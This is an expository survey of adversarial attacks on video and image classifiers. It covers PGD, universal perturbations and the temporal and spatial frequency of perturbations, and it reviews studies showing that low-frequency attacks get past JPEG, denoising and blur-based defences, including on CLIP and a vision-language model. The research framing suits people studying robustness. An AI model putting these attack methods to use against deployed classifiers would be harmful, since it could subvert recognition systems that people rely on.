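# Frequency and temporal consistency in adversarial attacks on video recognition

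## Video classifiers, adversarial perturbations and frequency

A video classifier is a model that labels a short clip, usually with the name of an action such as "high jump" or "playing the violin". Someone who knows enough about the model can usually make it mislabel a clip by changing the clip so slightly that a viewer hardly notices. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Image classifiers, from which video classifiers descend, have the same weakness.

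A perturbation added to a video is a pattern in time as well as space, unlike one added to a photograph. It can stay the same throughout the footage or change with every frame. A growing number of experiments test how far the weakness of video classifiers depends on how fine the pattern is within each frame and how it changes between frames. Understanding these experiments requires knowing how classifiers combine frames, what constraints apply to an attack, and what "frequency" means for something that varies in both space and time.

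### How classifiers combine frames

To a computer, a video is an array of numbers with dimensions T × H × W × C, where T is the number of frames, H and W are the numbers of pixel rows and columns in each frame, and C is the number of colour values per pixel, normally three. A still image has no time dimension, and families of video classifiers differ mainly in how they handle time.

3D convolutional networks treat time much as image networks treat height and width. An image network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3D kernel also spans a few consecutive frames. Depending on its trained weights, it can average neighbouring frames, subtract one from another, or do something in between. Each layer covers only a short span of time, so the network needs several layers to combine information from distant frames. *Over-the-Air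 Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) targeted I3D, a network of this type, because common video classifiers build on its architecture.

Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, argued against treating time as one more spatial axis, because a waving hand remains a hand throughout the wave while its motion is quick. Their network therefore runs two convolutional pathways at different frame rates. In their example configuration, the Slow pathway takes every sixteenth frame of a 64-frame clip, four in all, and the Fast pathway takes every second frame, 32 in all. The Fast pathway has an eighth as many channels (parallel maps of features), uses about a fifth of the computation, and passes its features to the Slow pathway at several depths. Kernels span several frames in every block of the Fast pathway, but only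 in the last two stages of the Slow pathway. Using such kernels earlier in the Slow pathway lowered accuracy, because the gap between frames is so long that a moving object has left the small window an early kernel covers.

Video transformers use attention instead of sliding kernels. They cut the video into blocks, turn each block into a vector called a token, and update every token with a weighted average of the others. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to cut the video. One samples frames and divides each into flat patches, so information from different frames is first combined in the attention layers. The other cuts "tubelets", blocks that span several frames, and so combines neighbouring frames before attention begins. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a video model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet footage, uses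 tubelets that span two frames and 16 by 16 pixels. A clip of 64 frames at 256 by 256 pixels then yields 8,192 tokens, and attention among all of them involves about 67 million pairs. To reduce this kind of computation, *ViViT* also proposes variants that attend within each time step and across time steps separately.

Attention by itself ignores order. *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) describes the standard transformer block as treating all tokens uniformly except for their positional encodings, which are numerical tags for place and time. A transformer therefore gets its information about frame order from these tags and from the inside of each tubelet. Training data also matter. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 partly on photographs, each repeated as a "video" of 16 identical frames, and gave them a quarter of the sampling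 weight, so a good part of the training data did not vary over time.

Classifiers rarely process a long video in full. At test time, Feichtenhofer and colleagues drew ten clips at even intervals, took three crops of each and averaged the 30 sets of scores. A perturbation that changes one clip's label may therefore leave the video's label unchanged, so reported results depend on whether the experimenters counted clips or videos. Other pipelines sample a fixed number of frames from a longer stretch, and the frames they discard have no effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026), which examines the internal features of V-JEPA 2, fed the model 64 frames sampled uniformly from 240-frame clips, or roughly one frame in four.

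### The rules of an attack and its score

Most experiments in this field limit the attacker with an L-infinity budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark for 30 video classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for white-box attacks. This allows a change of up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each pixel of each frame separately, so a perturbation that flickers by reversing its sign at every frame uses no more of the budget than one that never changes.

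Within that limit the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the model's loss, the number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(s)}, y)\right)$$

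Here x⁽ˢ⁾ is the input after s steps, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss most. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same amount α, regardless of the size of its gradient. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker repeats this a fixed number of times. A single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method. I-FGSM, a name common in the video literature, is the repeated form of that method and is nearly the same as PGD.

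PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the evidence that it comes close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images of digits and small objects, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. The final perturbations, however, were about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles near 90 degrees, so many quite different perturbations did about equal damage. A frequency analysis of one PGD perturbation therefore covers only one of many, and the choice of algorithm may have influenced which one was found.

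A white-box attack uses the model's own gradients, so it assumes full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another whose gradients are unknown, which is harder. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, to build a model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack in their tests and more than 64% against transfer attacks. The distinction also matters for questions about frequency, because a perturbation that transfers must exploit something the two models share, whereas a white-box result may reflect a quirk of one network.

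A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that works on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) required the pattern to stay below a set size and to change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the attacker chooses. They computed one pattern for each of six image classifiers from 10,000 photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The patterns changed 78% to 94% of labels on 50,000 new photographs. They also transferred to the other classifiers, but unevenly. The pattern for the network VGG-19 changed 54% to 74% of labels on the other five, while the one for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. For video, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, use a universal perturbation with a fixed number of frames and repeat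 it end to end to cover the whole clip.

Two measures of an attack's success are common. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, usually counted only among those it classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80% of clean videos correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify half of those without correcting its other errors, the success rate is 50% and robust accuracy is 40%.

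Some papers use the term "fooling ratio" instead, but they define it differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct, while the *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks* paper counts adversarial videos that the model misclassifies. The choice of denominator can also change a result considerably. The six classifiers that Kim and colleagues attacked on the Kinetics-400 dataset average 71.4% accuracy on clean videos, so a blank perturbation would score 28.6% if every wrong answer counted as a success, but zero if only videos first classified correctly were included.

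### Frequency in space and in time

Spatial frequency describes how fast pixel values change across a frame. It is low for broad shading and high for fine texture. Temporal frequency describes how fast a single pixel changes from frame to frame, and it is low for slow drift and high for flicker. A perturbation's spatial and temporal frequencies are independent. A uniform flash of the whole screen has the lowest possible spatial frequency but can have a high temporal frequency, while fine grain that never moves has a high spatial frequency and the lowest possible temporal frequency. In ordinary footage, motion links the two. For example, when a finely striped shirt moves across the picture, the pixels it passes over flicker.

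The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) makes these descriptions exact. For a sequence x(0), …, x(N−1), such as the values of one pixel over N frames, the textbook chapter *Fourier Theorems for the DFT* defines the spectrum as

$$X(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i nk/N}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1.$$

Each coefficient X(k) measures how strongly the sequence contains a wave that completes k cycles over the N frames. At k = 0 the wave is constant, and X(0) is the sum of the values. For real-valued sequences, X(k) and X(N − k) have equal magnitude and describe the same frequency, so the fastest wave is at k = N/2, which alternates at every frame. This is the Nyquist frequency, one cycle per two samples, and it is the highest frequency a sampled signal can carry.

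Parseval's identity, in the form that *Rayleigh Energy Theorem (Parseval's Theorem)* gives it, connects the two descriptions:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} |x(n)|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} |X(k)|^2.$$

The left side is the energy of the sequence, the sum of its squared values. The right side divides the same energy among frequencies, so a statement such as "most of the perturbation is high-frequency" refers to a definite share of the total energy.

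A perturbation might brighten or darken a pixel by at most one unit in each of eight frames. Three such patterns show how little this limit constrains the way a perturbation changes over time.

| Pattern | Values over eight frames | Temporal spectrum, \|X(k)\|² | Energy | Summed squared frame differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 | 64 at k = 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Step | +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 −1 | 27.3 at k = 1 and 7; 4.7 at k = 3 and 5 | 8 | 8 |
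| Alternating | +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 | 64 at k = 4 | 8 | 32 |

The last column gives the sum of squared changes between consecutive frames, with the final frame followed by the first, as in the DFT. The step pattern has two jumps of size 2, one in the middle and one at the wrap-around, and each contributes 4. The alternating pattern has eight such jumps. All three patterns have the same maximum and energy, so an attack under an L-infinity budget could use any of them.

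Frame differences and temporal frequency are in fact two readings of one quantity. Subtracting from each frame the one before it multiplies each coefficient X(k) by a factor whose squared size is 4 sin²(πk/N), and Parseval's identity then gives

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} |x(n)-x(n-1)|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{N}\right)|X(k)|^2.$$

The weight is 0 for a component that is constant over time and rises to 4 at the Nyquist frequency. A perturbation with much of its energy at high temporal frequencies must therefore differ sharply between neighbouring frames, at least in its pixel values.

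For still images, the DFT runs over rows and columns together, and filtering means deleting some of the coefficients and transforming back. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, define a low-pass filter of bandwidth B as one that keeps a B-by-B square of coefficients around the lowest frequency and sets the rest to zero. Their high-pass filter keeps a square of the same size around the highest frequency. There is no fixed boundary between "high" and "low", and Yin and colleagues use the terms relative to natural images, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. When they measure the share of high-frequency energy in the distortions of 32-by-32 images, their high-pass filter keeps a 27-by-27 square, which is 71% of all coefficients, so pure random noise would count as about 71% high-frequency. In video, one can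 also filter along time, with or without filtering along rows and columns.

Many papers instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes a signal as a sum of cosines with real coefficients. The DCT implicitly extends the sequence in mirror image beyond its ends, so the last frame is not adjacent to the first. With suitable scaling, it preserves energy as the DFT does but distributes it differently, so a cut-off in one transform has no exact equivalent in the other. For example, the alternating pattern, which occupies a single DFT frequency, has 82% of its energy in the highest of eight DCT coefficients and the rest in three lower ones.

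The step pattern also shows that an attack's sign operation can add high frequencies to a perturbation. Suppose a model's gradient varied over the eight frames as a pure slow wave, one cycle per clip, positive in the first half and negative in the second. A sign step would turn that wave into the step pattern, with about 15% of its energy at k = 3 and 5, where the gradient had none. High-frequency energy in a PGD perturbation is thus poor evidence about the model unless the experimenter allows for the sign operation. Filtering can also push a perturbation past its size limit. Deleting k = 3 and 5 from the step pattern leaves a smooth wave that peaks at 1.21, where the limit is 1, although its energy has fallen from 8 to 6.8. The experimenter has to shrink or clip a filtered perturbation to compare it fairly with the original, and clipping puts some of the deleted frequencies back.

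Frame sampling can also change a pattern's apparent frequency. The University of Utah's *Class 25 (Resampling)* notes define downsampling by two as keeping every other sample. Applied to the eight frames, this leaves the constant pattern as +1 +1 +1 +1 and the step pattern as +1 +1 −1 −1. The alternating pattern also becomes +1 +1 +1 +1, so the fastest flicker in the original is now indistinguishable from no flicker. This is aliasing, in which a fast pattern appears as a slower one because too few samples remain to capture it. According to *Downsampling and Aliasing*, the remedy is to apply a low-pass filter before discarding samples. Averaging each pair of frames, a crude version of such a filter, would have cancelled the alternating pattern and left the constant one unchanged.

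SlowFast samples one frame in every sixteen for its Slow pathway and one in every two for its Fast pathway, without averaging beforehand. A perturbation that alternates between successive frames of the Fast pathway's input is at the Nyquist frequency there, but it is constant in the Slow pathway, which takes every eighth of those frames. Video transformers raise the same issue inside the tubelet. Arnab and colleagues describe two ways to set the initial tubelet weights from an image model. One spreads the image weights equally over the tubelet's frames, which cancels an alternating pattern exactly when the tubelet has two frames. The other puts all the weight on a single frame, which turns the same pattern into a constant. Training then changes the weights, so neither initialization determines how the finished model responds. Still, "high temporal frequency" has to be defined relative to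 a particular stage of a particular pipeline. For the same reason, it matters whether an attacker alters the video file or only the frames already sampled from it.

### Two meanings of consistency, and two hypotheses

The word "consistency" has two senses in this literature. Kim and colleagues use "temporal consistency" to describe how similar a video's frames are as represented by an image model. They pass each frame through an image classifier, take the features from an intermediate layer, and compute the cosine similarity between frames, which is the dot product of the two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In ordinary videos, neighbouring frames have high similarity.

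*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for reducing the computation that adversarial training needs. It uses "consistency" to mean that a model gives the same output for differently altered versions of one video. One of its penalties, the "temporal consistency loss", measures the divergence between a model's predictions for a clip with and without adversarial noise, and does not compare neighbouring frames. In this report, "temporal consistency" means similarity between frames, and "prediction consistency" means agreement between outputs. Adding a constant pattern to every frame preserves temporal consistency, since all pixel differences between frames stay the same, but it may still break prediction consistency by changing the model's output.

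Two explanations of the weakness follow from these ideas. The first is that a perturbation succeeds because its energy lies in frequency bands where the classifier is sensitive, and that the same energy in other bands would have less effect. Wang and colleagues build on a version of this explanation, assuming that adversarial noise is mostly in high-frequency detail. A finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fits loosely. Five universal perturbations for one network looked similar even though they were almost uncorrelated pixel by pixel, as patterns would if they shared the same frequencies but had their crests and troughs in different positions.

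The rival explanation is that attacks on video work by disrupting the relation between frames. A classifier trained on footage in which each frame resembles the last may depend on that resemblance, so a perturbation that breaks it could succeed whatever its frequencies. Kim and colleagues based their attack on this idea.

The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because, by the identity for frame differences, shifting a perturbation's energy towards high temporal frequencies is the same in pixels as making its frames less similar. The step and alternating patterns, for example, contain the same eight frames in a different order. Reordering a perturbation's frames preserves its budget, its energy and each frame's spatial frequencies, but changes both its temporal spectrum and the relation between neighbouring frames. If the attack then fails, timing mattered, but either hypothesis could explain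 why. Separating them would require perturbations with matching spatial and temporal spectra that differ in how much they reduce the similarity of the frames' features inside a model.

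## Which spatial frequencies fool image classifiers

Researchers first asked which frequencies matter in adversarial attacks when studying still images. Gradient attacks tend to produce perturbations that look like fine grain, and by the late 2010s many researchers believed that adversarial perturbations were high-frequency. If so, compressing every image as a JPEG before classification, which discards much of its fine detail, would remove most of the attack and little of the picture. Yin and colleagues identify several proposed defences of this kind, all unsuccessful.

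The belief combines two claims that need different experiments: where an unrestricted attacker puts the perturbation's energy, and whether an attacker limited to some frequencies can still fool the model. A defence that deletes high frequencies works only if attacks fail without them. The grainy look of ordinary perturbations doesn't establish this, because it is evidence only about what unrestricted attackers do.

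### Fourier heat maps and attack spectra

Yin and colleagues measured a classifier's sensitivity to one spatial frequency at a time. They took a pattern U(i, j) that consists of a single wave, so that its two-dimensional Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at position (i, j) and its mirror image. They then added the wave to a test image X:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The pattern has an L2 norm of 1 (its squared pixel values sum to 1), so v sets the size of the perturbation. The sign r is randomly +1 or −1, and each colour channel gets its own wave. Testing the classifier on many images perturbed this way gives an error rate for that frequency. Repeating the test for every frequency gives a grid of error rates called the Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequency at the centre.

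For a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, the map showed high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave a similar map on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers also mapped two other CIFAR-10 models, one adversarially trained and one trained on images with added random noise. Both were far more robust than the normal model at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. When the researchers confined random noise to the 3-by-3 square of lowest frequencies, the normal model made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

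A heat map measures average sensitivity and gives little information about the worst case, because it involves no search for a damaging pattern. Its waves are also large. On the 0 to 255 scale, the researchers' CIFAR-10 waves, which have a norm of 4, peak at about 45 in one 32-by-32 colour channel, and their ImageNet waves peak at about 25 in a 224-by-224 image. Attack budgets are usually 8 or 16. At a size of around 39, larger than the ImageNet setting, certain single waves cut ImageNet accuracy below 10% while leaving the pictures recognisable to a person.

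The researchers ran PGD, an optimised attack, on every test image, kept the perturbations that succeeded, and averaged the magnitudes of their Fourier coefficients. Against the normally trained model, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they are "high-frequency" only by comparison with natural images. The sign step in PGD could account for some of this evenness, since a pattern of random, unrelated signs also has an even spectrum. But the models must have shaped the spectra too, because the perturbations against the adversarially trained model were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are.

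These results explain why deleting high frequencies did not make a model robust. The normal model is fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can still use the low frequencies after a filter removes the high ones. Yin and colleagues inferred this from the heat maps and did not run the low-frequency attack themselves. They trained a CIFAR-10 model behind a low-pass filter and tested it on ordinary image corruptions. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 73% to 89%, but it fell from 90% to 82% on foggy images and from 82% to 69% on images with reduced contrast. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, which the filter had made the model depend on more.

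One of their experiments also shows a limit of the whole approach. They trained a model on images containing random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46%, against 74% for a model trained without the noise. Fog and the noise have matching spectra, but their energy is arranged differently across the picture, and this difference mattered more than the matching spectra.

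### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Direct tests of low-frequency attacks came from research on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can submit images to a model and see its outputs but has no access to its gradients. Such attacks try many random changes, most of which are wasted. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) proposed drawing the changes only from low frequencies, by generating random values for the lowest DCT coefficients, setting the rest to zero and transforming back to pixels.

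In an initial test without optimisation, low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than unrestricted noise of the same size. Of the settings tested, noise confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction (one coefficient in 64) worked best, and unrestricted noise worked worst.

They then built the restriction to low frequencies into two existing attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the model still misclassifies the result. It needed a median of 4,020 queries with ordinary noise to bring the average change down to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and 1,128 with low-frequency noise. The second attack aims for a particular wrong label, using a gradient estimated from the model's scores on randomly altered copies of an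 image. Using low-frequency noise reduced its median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

The lower query counts show that low-frequency perturbations are easier to find by chance, but not how much larger a perturbation must be when an attacker uses only low frequencies. To measure this, Guo and colleagues used a white-box attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and restricted it to fewer and fewer of the lowest-frequency coefficients. The last column gives the typical size of the resulting perturbations, as a root-mean-square change per pixel value.

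| Share of coefficients allowed | Number of coefficients | Success rate | Typical change (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/64 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/256 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/1,024 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

With one coefficient in 64, the attack still succeeded every time, and its perturbations were only about 1.6 times as large, so low frequencies were enough to fool this model. They also worked against a model that compressed its inputs with JPEG. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against that model, while the low-frequency version reached the same target of about 8 within 30,000 queries. The attacker did not need to know which transformation the defender had used.

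Restricting an attack to low frequencies also shrinks the space it has to search, and the smaller space alone might explain the gain. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, controlled for this with four masks that each keep the same number of DCT coefficients: the lowest, the highest, a middle band, or a random selection. At their main setting, each mask kept about 18% of the coefficients of a 299-by-299 image. They ran a variant of I-FGSM through each mask on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label. The low-frequency mask outperformed the other three throughout, so the size of the search space does not explain the gain.

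Sharma and colleagues attacked several models, including an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from a NeurIPS 2017 competition. Each defence altered the image before passing it to a classifier, for example by removing noise or resizing it at random. To compare the defences fairly, they fed the altered images from each one to the same adversarially trained network. Unrestricted attacks did much worse against the defended models than against the undefended one, while low-frequency attacks did about equally well against both. The winning defence, a trained noise remover, gave no more protection than the adversarially trained network alone.

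Against the undefended network, by contrast, the low-frequency mask made the attack less effective, and it did not help perturbations transfer from one undefended model to another. This is expected, because an attacker who can use every frequency can also choose a low-frequency perturbation, so the restriction cannot help an attacker who finds the best perturbation available. Where the restricted attack did better on the adversarially trained network, with a single step or with a chosen wrong label, the unrestricted search must have been missing good solutions. With ten steps and free choice of the wrong label, the unrestricted attack did as well as the restricted one. Much of the apparent robustness of these defences was therefore due to weaknesses in the attacks used to test them.

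The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Against the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, at ε = 8/255, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all 32 by 32 frequencies, on 46.4% with the lowest 16 by 16, and on 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. The model already misclassifies 12.9% of clean images, so the smallest band added only 13.6 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues attributed the difference to the small images, which leave little room for a varied spectrum.

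At ε = 16/255, their perturbations confined to the lowest 128 by 128 coefficients or fewer were also visible as smooth blotches, though the pictures remained recognizable. Unrestricted perturbations with the same ε were much harder to see. An L-infinity budget limits every frequency equally, but people notice some frequencies more than others. "Equally vulnerable at 16/255" therefore refers to perturbations with the same pixel limit, and an attacker who has to stay unnoticed may be worse off at low frequencies.

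### Later models

These experiments, all from 2018 and 2019, tested convolutional networks that larger models have since replaced. Two studies from early 2026 examine similar questions in vision-language models, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, using PGD with ε = 8/255 on 400 multiple-choice questions. After each step they restricted the perturbation to low frequencies, restricted it to high frequencies, or left it unrestricted. The attack succeeded on 79% of questions with low frequencies, 82% with high frequencies and 81% with no restriction. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The attack clips the perturbation after filtering, which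 can reintroduce the removed frequencies, but the measured spectra confirmed that the two bands stayed largely separate.

The result shows that either band is enough to fool this model at this budget. It is weaker evidence that the bands are equally effective, because all three attacks changed about 95% of the answers, leaving little room for difference. The model was also unstable to begin with. Wani and colleagues found that unoptimised random noise in any band changed about half of its answers, while rotating the image changed 12%. A smaller budget, at which some attacks fail, would better test which band does more damage.

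Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, studied CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors and classifies an image by finding the description whose vector is closest. They blurred 1,000 ImageNet photographs step by step and recorded how far each image's vector moved. The vectors of clean photographs, and of photographs with random noise, changed gradually. The vectors of attacked photographs changed abruptly once blurring had removed the middle and high frequencies, even when the attack had altered no pixel by more than 1/255. Attacks on CLIP that can use any frequency therefore rely mostly on the middle and high ones.

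They also ran attacks within separate bands. Low-frequency attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and at that size they left visible wavy marks. This is the clearest evidence in either study that attacks in one band do more damage for the same budget. However, the bands may not have contained the same number of coefficients. Rings of equal width around the lowest frequency contain more coefficients the further out they lie, so a high-frequency attacker has more to adjust. Sharma and colleagues had ruled out that difference by giving every mask the same number of coefficients.

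In a third measurement, Nie and colleagues found that 89% to 95% of the energy of the loss gradient lay at middle and high frequencies across four versions of CLIP. This is less informative than it looks, because those bands also contain most of the coefficients. Their defence uses a low-pass filter with a radius of 40, which passes about 10% of the coefficients of a 224-by-224 image and 4.5% of those of a 336-by-336 image. The low-frequency shares they measured were 10% to 11% for the three versions that take the smaller size and 5% for the one that takes the larger. If the low band ended near that radius, a gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would have given nearly the same figures.

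The defence gave little protection against an attack outside the favoured bands. It flags images whose vectors move too far under blurring and then adjusts them towards their blurred versions. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from almost zero to 58.9%. Nie and colleagues then tried an attack that shifts the colours of the entire image, without an L-infinity limit, and this change survives blurring. Accuracy was 3.7% with the defence and 2.2% without it.

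Other recent measurements of unrestricted attacks differ on which frequency band the attacks favour. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Perturbations against a normally trained ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency energy than those against the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, and more middle-band energy than those against the other two ImageNet models, one of which was adversarially trained. The favoured band may also depend on architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the effective part of a perturbation lies in the middle and high bands for convolutional networks, but in the low and middle bands for transformers. The versions of CLIP that Nie and colleagues tested are transformers, so this pattern has exceptions.

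The choice of measure adds to the disagreement. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelets, which are short localised waves, to split images into frequency bands and compared the clean and attacked versions of each band. The upper half of the spectrum changed more than the lower half, but when they divided the spectrum into eight bands, the largest change was in the upper part of the lowest quarter. They concluded that perturbations lie in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. They measured change by the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked contents of a band, which falls further where the original image has little energy, so a perturbation with equal energy in every band would appear concentrated in the bands where the image has little.

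### Preferred bands and sufficient bands

Most of the conflict disappears if one keeps apart the bands that an attacker prefers and the bands that suffice. A preferred band is one where an unrestricted attack puts much of its energy. A band is sufficient, for a given model and budget, if an attack confined to it still succeeds. A simplified case shows how the two are related. Suppose the loss changes linearly for small perturbations, with gradient g, and the attacker may use any perturbation whose L2 norm is at most ρ. The best choice points along g and raises the loss by ρ‖g‖. The share of its energy that falls in a band B is then

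$$p_B = \frac{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2},$$

where g_B is the part of the gradient that lies in the band. An attacker confined to B can do no better than follow g_B, which raises the loss by

$$\rho\,\lVert g_B\rVert = \rho\,\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{p_B}.$$

To do as much damage as before, this attacker needs a budget 1/√p_B times as large. A band with only 10% of the energy is far from preferred, but an attacker with about 3.2 times the budget can still do the same damage with it. Real networks are not linear and most of these experiments used L-infinity budgets, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does show why a small share of the energy does not mean that a band is safe.

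The ResNet-50 measurements can be read the same way. Guo and colleagues needed perturbations about 1.6 times as large when they used only the lowest-frequency coefficients, one in 64 of the total. In the linear case, that would mean that 40% of the useful gradient lay in less than 2% of the coefficients. Low frequencies were unusually effective for their number, although an attacker free to use all frequencies would still have put most of the energy into the higher ones. This also explains how random low-frequency noise could be more effective than ordinary noise. A random perturbation spreads its energy over all the available directions, so it works better when those directions are few and effective.

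The perturbation budget accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the 2026 studies. One found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP need larger perturbations, and the other found that attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B can succeed in either frequency band at 8/255. Both findings could be true of the same model, but nobody has yet shown this, since the two groups tested different models on different tasks.

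Adversarial training changes both the preferred and the sufficient bands. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained model shift towards low frequencies, and Sharma and colleagues found that low frequencies remain sufficient against adversarially trained ImageNet models. The simplest reading is that training reduced the weakness at high frequencies more than at low ones, and that attacks shifted to exploit the remaining low-frequency weakness. The CIFAR-10 results also fit this reading. Success fell as the band narrowed because even an attack that prefers low frequencies is weaker when restricted to them. Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency robustness is inherently hard to achieve or whether the attacks used in training rarely produce low-frequency examples.

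The frequencies a perturbation uses also depend on the attacker's method. Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined for this reason. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) supports their warning with an attack that alters an image's compressed representation inside a generative model and then decodes it back to pixels. Its perturbations lie close to zero frequency, while attacks that alter pixels directly have much more high-frequency energy. A filter tuned to the spectrum of PGD would miss most of such a perturbation.

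A fair ranking of frequency bands would require giving each band the same number of coefficients and finding the budget each needs to reach the same success rate. Existing experiments each do part of this. Sharma and colleagues equalised the number of coefficients but used only one budget for each type of attack. Nie and colleagues varied the budget, but probably with bands of unequal size. Wani and colleagues used a single budget, at which nearly every prediction changed. Video poses the same problem with many more bands to compare, because it adds temporal frequency.

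## Why classifiers are sensitive to particular frequencies

The frequencies a classifier is vulnerable to may depend on its training images, its architecture or its training method. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the images by attacking ResNet-18 classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. They found that the vulnerable frequencies changed with the dataset and concluded that adversarial examples are not inherently high-frequency or low-frequency.

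### The same attack on three datasets

Their attack, DCT-PGD, is a form of PGD restricted to chosen frequencies. Each step filters the gradient and then takes the sign:

$$\delta = \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\big(M \odot D(\nabla_x L)\big)\right)$$

D is the DCT, D⁻¹ is its inverse, and M is a mask that is 1 for the chosen coefficients and 0 for the rest. The circled dot means entry-by-entry multiplication. Because the sign comes last, every pixel moves by the full step α and the perturbation needs no rescaling. But the sign operation also puts some energy back at frequencies the mask had removed, as happened with the step pattern earlier. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, which blurs the boundaries between the frequencies they compare. When they examined gradients under L2 attacks, whose steps do not use the sign, they found the same differences between datasets.

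The attacks targeted each of 64 frequencies in turn, numbered from lowest to highest, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to the normally trained model, and low-frequency attacks did the most damage to the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the normally trained models were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the whole spectrum. The belief that adversarial training moves a model's weakness from high to low frequencies is therefore based largely on results from CIFAR-10.

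The datasets also differ in how much a model needs each frequency band to learn the task. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with some frequencies deleted at random and tested them on intact images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

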